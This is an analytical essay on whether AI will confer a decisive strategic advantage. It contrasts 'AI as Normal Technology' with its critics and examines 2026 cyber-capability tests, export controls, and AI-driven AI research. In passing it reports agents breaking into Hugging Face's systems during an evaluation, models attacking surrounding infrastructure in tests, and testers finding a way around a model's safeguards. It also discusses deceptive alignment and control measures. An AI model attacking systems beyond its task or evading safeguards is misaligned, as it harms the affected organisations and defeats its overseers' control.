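Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known critics of the idea that AI will suddenly become decisive. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. In September they answered common misreadings of it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A year after the essay appeared, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

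Although they call AI a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to transform the economy, and their expectations for its effect on jobs are at the more aggressive end of what economists predict. They also accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they doubt that greater capability quickly turns into power over the world, because people first have to build products, change their habits and rewrite rules. They expect this to take decades, which would give governments many chances to intervene.

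### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that forecasts about AI often merge. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion brings the products into general use. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. In his example, the large language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adoption means individuals creating simple apps with the editor, and adaptation would bring extreme personalization.

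Each stage has its own limit on speed. A product has to work reliably, and developers learn slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

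Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from medicine of software that tested well but failed in practice. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of prediction about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They expect adoption to remain slow wherever errors are dangerous, partly because of regulation.

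Electricity shows how slow the last stage can be. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified found it saved them little. The gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers, which took a lot of experimentation in one industry after another.

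Counts of AI users can hide this lag. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. According to the guide, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose a "thinking" model on any given day almost a year after OpenAI first released one. These numbers are too old to show how much people use AI now, but they do show that access is a poor measure of use.

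On this view, faster research would change little. If a new capability took 2 years to invent, 3 to turn into products, 5 to win its first serious users, and 20 to reshape the organizations that use it, then even instant invention would save only 2 of the 30 years. These numbers are made up, and in reality the stages overlap and feed back into one another.

| Years spent on | Invention | Products | Early adoption | Adaptation | Total |
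|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Invention ten times faster | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 28.2 |
| Invention and products ten times faster | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 20 | 25.5 |
| Everything ten times faster | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Making research ten times faster saves less than two years out of thirty. The total falls sharply only if AI also speeds up adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with their opponents mainly about adaptation, although most news about AI is about invention.

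### Limits that self-improvement leaves in place

For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor give little space to recursive self-improvement, on which most of the argument for a threshold depends. In the guide they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Even with a better model, people would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. Testing an economic policy means trying it on real people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will and should refuse to let such experiments multiply quickly. Institutions can be even slower to change. Air traffic control runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain.

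"AI as Normal Technology" does not predict slow technical progress. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which its authors found strange because they had never claimed that capabilities would stall. They wrote that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

In the treaty example above, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a low *d*, like state C, and a rise in *c* would not change their position. But they would object to the calculation itself, and would probably decline to give a number for *d*. An AI catastrophe has no past record from which to estimate its probability, as car crashes do, and no precise model from which to calculate it, as poker does. Forecasters' estimates of that probability often differ by orders of magnitude.

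In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. One kind of technical news should therefore raise their *d* after all, though they don't say by how much or what would count as recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and they expected AI's share of AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment of arrival. They also write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale, so a government that relies on them can't assume its mistake would be small.

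Narayanan and Kapoor's case against loss of control is largely separate from their economic argument, and they accept that a reader may be persuaded only by the economics. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans lose control of a system, however capable, only if it also acquires power. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping power from it and so concentrate on giving it safe goals. They would concentrate instead on limiting its power. Engineers can audit and monitor a system, give it access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a safety limit, and use simpler, more reliable AI to supervise it.

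Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ran red lights or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. Such tests should catch clumsy systems, but they are less likely to catch a system that behaves well in tests and badly once it has power, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect it. That gives reason for hope, but they offer no measurements showing that detection will keep up as systems improve.

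### Ding's theory of rising powers

If the gains come from use, the country that uses a technology best should benefit more than the country that invents it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues this in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In his view, a great power overtakes its rivals by spreading general-purpose technologies through its whole economy, which keeps its productivity growing faster than theirs for decades. The country can then convert its wealth into military strength and influence.

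His strongest example against the usual view is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914, which he explains to Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Britain was the leading economy in 1870. Political scientists often explain Germany's challenge to Britain by its lead in chemicals, the most advanced industry of the day. If leading in the newest industry decided the outcome, Germany would have been the natural successor, but the United States overtook Britain in both efficiency and size.

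Ding attributes this to interchangeable manufacture, which means making parts uniform enough to fit any copy of a machine. American firms applied the method to sewing machines, bicycles and many other devices, which raised productivity in one sector after another. Although other countries had more inventive genius and better research centres, the United States had closer links between people at the technical frontier and the entrepreneurs and engineers who could use their ideas. It also had a more practical kind of mechanical engineering, which land-grant universities taught across the country, not just at elite institutions.

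Ding gives similar accounts of other periods in an interview with The Wire China. He attributes Britain's earlier rise, between 1760 and 1840, to cheap iron, which made early mechanization possible. Japan captured large shares of the consumer electronics and semiconductor markets in the late twentieth century and reached about 90 percent of American productivity. It then stalled, partly because it trained too few software engineers to spread computers through the rest of its economy. Ding draws on these cases to recommend that the United States train many more ordinary engineers who can adapt existing AI models to particular businesses, for instance by investing in community colleges.

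The theory concerns economic leadership, which requires much less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The United States of 1914, for example, could not have dominated all its rivals together. The theory doesn't rule out lasting dominance, since a country that spread AI far better than anyone else might gain it slowly through growth, as in Davidson's argument. But it suggests that the lead would depend on millions of decisions by firms and workers, and that no particular training run would mark the moment it became decisive.

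A larger doubt is that AI might do some of the work of its own diffusion. In each of Ding's cases, engineers who could fit a new technology to a particular trade were scarce. If AI did that work well, the shortage that held back Japan would matter much less. The historical record can't settle this, because no earlier general-purpose technology could redesign a factory or teach mechanical engineering.

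### A reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Scott Alexander and others in the group answer Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that sepsis tools and criminal-risk scores are outdated examples from the 2010s, when an institution had to buy, install and approve a specialized product to use AI. A language model is general, and enough like a human assistant that a doctor or lawyer can start using it without asking anyone. They therefore expect the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, to determine how fast AI is adopted.

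The two sides disagree even about how much doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Both results could be accurate, because clinical decisions include more than second opinions on a diagnosis. But figures this far apart can't show how fast AI is spreading through medicine, and each side can use them to support its view.

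More important for the threshold, the AI Futures Project says its thesis depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and have strong reasons to apply a new model to their own research immediately. Inside such a company, the 25 years of early adoption and adaptation in the table above might shrink to months. This is a strong objection to any claim that diffusion would delay an intelligence recursion. It also shows that the line between development and deployment is less clear than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, since a model that does research for its developer is in use before any customer has access to it.

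Effects outside the laboratory are harder to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept recursive self-improvement and still ask how the resulting system would get a drug through trials or rebuild a power grid. The AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligence could help overcome such obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape, and that it could learn from far less data than present systems. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed were not inevitable. That example shows that developers have much to gain from using data better, but it is weaker evidence that a superintelligence could shorten a drug trial, where much of the delay comes from waiting to see what happens to the patients.

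The AI Futures Project also doubts that organizations are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, the chatbot on X, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The episode is evidence against the idea that companies must show that a system is reliable before it reaches a large public, although nobody died and a chatbot is far from the consequential uses that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

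### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with their critics about how far AI can surpass people. They think chess is a poor guide because few other tasks depend so much on speed of calculation. They argue that in many fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that trained people are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the human level. It points out that an observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then found ways of combining many forecasts that did better still.

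Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their self-interest.

The persuasion prediction now looks doubtful. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Canvassers are trained humans doing their own job, so a margin that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were close to the limit of persuasion.

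But the result does not strictly refute the prediction, because it does not meet a condition that Narayanan and Kapoor set in 2025. An earlier study had tested whether an AI could talk people into giving up a £20 bonus to charity. They considered this weak evidence, since people often give to charity willingly, and said it did not necessarily show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to the donations in 2026, and they raised it before that result, so it is not an after-the-fact excuse. A decisive test would ask people to do something they had good reason to refuse, but no ethics committee is likely to approve a serious version of it. The narrow prediction may therefore remain unrefuted mainly because nobody can properly test it.

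In 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. The win shows that AI can compete with good human forecasters, but not that it can meaningfully outperform a trained team, because a tournament only ranks its entrants and the winner may be ahead by very little. If everyone near the top is close to the limit that chance imposes on accuracy, a competent AI should sometimes come first. A large margin over organized teams, sustained across several seasons, would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

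Any such comparison must also specify which tools people may use. The essay allows "simple automated tools", but the guide by the same authors counts skill with tools, including AI, as part of human ability and adds that better AI may improve both sides of the comparison. If people could consult the same AI they were competing against, they could hardly lose, so the prediction would be uninformative.

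Neither result shows that AI has become decisive. The persuasion result matters more, because Narayanan and Kapoor write that control will be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. The audits and approvals they rely on all involve people whom a persuasive system might convince.

### Turning capability into power

The essay's largest gap is military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave out because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. When they argue that countries need not race each other, they compare civilian AI with nuclear power, where the harm from carelessness falls mostly on the careless country, rather than with nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project objects that the military is central to any arms race, and that the American military depends on the same companies that build civilian AI. The US Department of Defense had just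 signed $800 million in contracts with four of them. This objection seems right. Even if the essay is right about the economy, it does not address a government's fear of a disarming strike.

Security and legal analysts have tried to fill that gap. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, avoids the dispute over dates by assuming that AGI is imminent or already exists. It argues that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The state that had it would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, which requires the AI to perform particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Sometimes this conversion might not work at all.

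CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could alter the balance of power. It could raise economic growth, give a state influence over the world's information, supply new military capabilities, escape human control, or upset politics at home and abroad. CNAS expects each to work in complicated ways and to have limits. But because the list includes loss of control, the report denies only that AGI would automatically lead to dominance. A state could still suffer a disaster with AGI even if it failed to convert it into power.

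The report also considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart if the arrival of AGI is neither discrete nor observable. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their guide, arguing that people might not know whether somebody had built AGI even afterwards. This complicates a halt as well as a race, since governments can't stop at a point they can't recognize. They would have to choose something measurable and explain why it is a good proxy for the danger.

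Some of CNAS's recommendations suggest that it thinks coming second could harm the United States. It advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. The first proposal makes little sense unless the leader might gain a serious advantage before others catch up. The second assumes that a follower could catch up. An analyst can therefore doubt that getting AGI first automatically brings dominance and still recommend many of the same policies as someone who believes it does.

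In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl makes a related argument against treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. He argues that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership. In the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races, including those to bring AI into national security organizations, spread it through the economy, and build it into the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country that wins the race to invent AI might still lose the others.

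The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but they see no equivalent moment in AI. They argue that a lead in AI lasts only if the leader permanently disables its rival, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Otherwise the competition continues. They want politicians who promise to win the race to admit which of these outcomes they have in mind.

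Believers in a dominance threshold could accept nearly all of this. Many of them expect the leader to stop rival programmes by threats or force. The lack of a finish line shows that a lead does not become permanent by itself, which is a useful correction to political speeches, but it doesn't show that a leader would be unable to make its lead permanent. To argue that, Arbel and Tokson also claim that rivals copy AI quickly and that even very advanced AI may be unable to neutralize nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to any network.

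"AI as Normal Technology" has good evidence on copying. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within four months of o1's release, although OpenAI had not explained its methods. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three months while Washington was tightening chip export controls.

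All of this assumes the present pace of progress. As the earlier examples showed, a lag of a few months would matter far more if research sped up tenfold. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would cause such a speed-up, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would run short. They also acknowledge exceptions to the rule that technology spreads. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and practical know-how that nobody can download. These exceptions matter for military power, since a rival that copied the model in four months might still need many years to build the weapons.

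Near the end, Arbel and Tokson turn to superintelligence, the case that most worries believers in a dominance threshold, and concede that its strategic advantages are "potentially enormous". From there on they argue that building it before anyone can reliably align it would be reckless. That may well be true, but it is an argument about loss of control, and they have largely stopped arguing that the advantages would be small.

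### Resilience and nonproliferation

The dispute matters for policy because each side's remedies could worsen the danger the other fears. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people, companies or countries can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls on chips, licences for developers, and bans on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Such policies make sense if powerful AI could become superintelligent, because governments can watch a few developers more easily than thousands.

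Narayanan and Kapoor expect these policies to do harm if AI is a normal technology. With fewer developers, more of the economy would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could expose everyone at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders would lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own software, while determined attackers could train their own models in secret. Only employees of a few companies would have the access that safety research requires. Power and wealth would become more concentrated, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit others than about AI acting on its own. They also think the controls would fail. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce the controls.

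They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project replies that this principle would rule out the measures against bias and inequality that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, since those rest on contested beliefs too. It compares their treatment of catastrophic AI as a "speculative" risk to the view of some commentators in early 2020 that it was irresponsible to prepare for a pandemic before there was proof that one was coming.

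Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of nonproliferation, by which they mean preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They would protect institutions such as the free press, increase technical expertise in government, require companies to report failures, protect whistleblowers, and build early warning systems. They think these measures would help whichever side is right, and the AI Futures Project supports several of them. The two camps have also been working on a joint statement. They disagree over a last group of measures, which includes releasing open models and dividing authority among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

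"AI as Normal Technology" therefore argues that a simple compromise is unlikely to work. Partly open models and moderately strict licences might leave a country with too little control to contain a superintelligence and too much concentration to be resilient.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies only partly to an international cap on training. If the cap held every company and country to the same limit, it would not obviously concentrate the market. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that an agreement between the United States and China to slow down would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. But inspectors would still have more to watch as training became cheaper, and everyone would give up some defensive and economic uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor ask that a policy remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind it prove wrong,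 so to win their support, a cap would have to be worthwhile even if superintelligence were impossible.

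## The most capable models of 2026 as a test

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues mainly from forecasts, and "AI as Normal Technology" mainly from history. In 2026, two new AI models gave both sides something to measure. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Both models can carry out long cyberattacks without human help. Cyberattacks are the most likely weapon for a country with a short lead, so they are a good test of the dominance argument. Government testers have also run the same tests on successive models, so their results show how quickly others caught up.

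### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step takeover of an entire company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

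The test networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a well-protected network with no planted route to the goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. At the start of December, it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

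This test had limits too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

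When one model never succeeds and the next always does, the apparent threshold comes partly from the kind of test. One failure can end a long attack, so small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. A model with the same chance of success at each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish 3 percent of the time if that chance were 90 percent and 52 percent of the time if it were 98 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty and models do retry, but steady improvement can still look like a sudden breakthrough when the only score is pass or fail.

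Tests with several levels of difficulty show a less dramatic change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level. The gains are very large for one generation, but Sol was already solving some of the hard challenges, and Astra still failed at most of them.

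### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as its first model at that level.

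Under OpenAI's definitions, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model can reach the level below, High, by giving people meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

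OpenAI made this assessment itself, using public and private tests and expert judgment, but it has some outside support. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI considers the behaviour it saw in Zero Energy consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

A company's safety threshold differs from a decisive one. OpenAI's definition concerns what a model can do to a target, while a decisive strategic advantage concerns what its holder can do, and keep doing, to every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Two companies could both reach Critical, but two rival states cannot both dominate each other. OpenAI's definition also leaves out how fast defenders repair their systems and how the victim might retaliate. A headline about a model crossing a "critical threshold" is therefore no evidence that *d*, the chance that a capability proves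 decisive, is high.

OpenAI's conduct fits this narrower meaning. It delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. It then put the model on sale, and by November ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use GPT-6.2 Astra for office work and programming. A state that thought it had a decisive weapon would be unlikely to sell access to it, even with the most dangerous functions blocked, though a company might sell what a government would prefer to keep.

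The Critical level bears more directly on loss of control, because OpenAI applies it to a model's unauthorized actions as well as to malicious users. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then based a test on this incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

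Later in September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because a model trained to avoid the misbehaviour its developers have already seen may still misbehave in situations they did not think to test. Neither result comes close to showing a system that nobody can stop. But governments need tests that predict behaviour outside the test to judge how near the loss-of-control threshold is, and these two pointed in opposite directions within a month.

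### The American order of June 2026

The US government did briefly try to keep AI models from foreigners. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company's account and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, but Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

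The order shows that American officials thought access to these models mattered for national security, but not that they expected dominance. A government that feared attacks on banks by foreign criminals would have the same reason to act. According to LBC, Anthropic objected that rival companies' models were similarly good at finding minor bugs. If so, the order protected a lead that was already small.

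The export order also shows how hoarding a technology hurts the country that does it. Davidson concluded that a leading country could outgrow the others only through a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. But the order cut off American customers along with foreign ones, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A government that kept such an order in force would slow the research that produces its lead. An export order also can't stop a rival from building its own model, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 thirty-four days after this one.

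### How long the lead lasted

The 32-step test allows a rough measurement of the lead.

| Model | Developer | Public date in 2026 | Finished, out of ten attempts | Days after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | 3 (later version: 6) | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | late April | 3 | at most 23 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | 1 | 100 |

A second American company matched the first result in just over three weeks at most. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, but OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a general way around those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version. Anthropic's caution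 therefore delayed public access to a similar capability by only a few weeks, and the strength of the safeguards on the public version is uncertain.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so its developer, Moonshot, cannot withdraw it. In a joint assessment with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that models able to finish the test were "no longer exclusive to a small set". But the 100 days in the table understate how far Moonshot trails the leading developers. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models by then reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

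Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so by that measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. First successes are a poor guide with only ten attempts. A model with a one in ten chance of finishing would fail all ten about 35 percent of the time, so an earlier model might have had the same ability without finishing in any of its attempts.

A broader comparison, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from July, puts the best open-weight models it tested, both Chinese, 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns that the estimate covers only cyber tasks and supports no inference about other capabilities. It adds that the estimate cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made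 in April.

Some evidence on the second point has appeared since. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that Kimi K3 could solve part of a test on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. The best closed models kept a clear advantage in long operations, where they recovered better from setbacks. In December Haigh put the lag of open-weight models at 4 to 6 months and expected them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. He took the lag figure from AISI's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

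The lead changed hands even faster among the American companies, where GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, held it for less than a season. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that, within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some programming tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a general index of ability. When GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 17 November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and the original Astra about 57.

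### AI in AI research

The dominance argument depends on AI starting to speed up AI research, which would turn a short lead into a long one. It can hold even if no model is decisive today. Most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from the AI companies themselves.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling of progress. OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2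 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI, applying its own threshold, rates High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

Anthropic's two findings may seem to conflict, but simple arithmetic reconciles them. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 26 of those days' work instantly. The remaining 74 days still have to pass, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the working time, and to multiply it by ten it would have to remove 90 percent. (Anthropic's index measures who leads the work, which is not the same as time saved, so 1.35 is only a guide.)

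The same arithmetic should make doubters cautious. Going from 0 to 50 percent only doubles the project's original pace, while going from 80 to 90 percent raises it from five times the original to ten. An index like Anthropic's could therefore rise for a long time with little visible effect before increases near the end had a large one. The absence of a doubling in 2026 is good evidence that no runaway process had begun, but much weaker evidence that none will begin.

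Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A weaker loop still speeds up progress, but its gains shrink until they run out. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *r* times as large, which produces another in the same proportion. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they add up to 20 percent. If *r* is 0.9, they add up to 100 percent. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains never shrink and the total has no limit.

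The point where *r* reaches 1 is the nearest thing in this dispute to a real threshold, but it would be hard to see from outside. After four rounds, a loop with an *r* of 0.9 would have produced about 34 percent, and one with an *r* of 1 would have produced 40 percent. Noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. *r* may also rise as AI takes over more of the work, or fall as the easy discoveries run out and chips become scarce. Even a loop that sustains itself could run too slowly to make anybody dominant.

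### Two readings of a lag of months

People who doubt that a decisive threshold exists can point to how quickly a dangerous capability spread in 2026. It appeared at one American company, a second company had it within weeks, and a Chinese model that anyone could download had some of it by the summer. No government gained lasting power over another. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a lead to end this way, as would Dan Wang.

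Someone who believes in a decisive threshold can accept all of these dates and still argue that a lag of months will matter more once automated research speeds up progress. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the speedup is small for now. Even at 1.35 times the old pace, a lag of four to seven months would equal only about five to nine months of progress at the old pace.

By one measure, the lead has not shrunk. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long human experts would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the models released in April exceeded that trend. The typical open-weight lag in 2025 was about 8 months, or one doubling, so the leaders could handle tasks about twice as long. By mid-2026 the lag had fallen to about 5.5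 months, but this was slightly more than one doubling at the faster rate, so the leaders could handle tasks about 2.2 times as long. The midpoints are rough, but they show that followers can get closer in time while the capability gap stays the same or grows, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. That gap matters most for anything that depends on sheer capability, such as breaking a defence that a weaker model cannot break.

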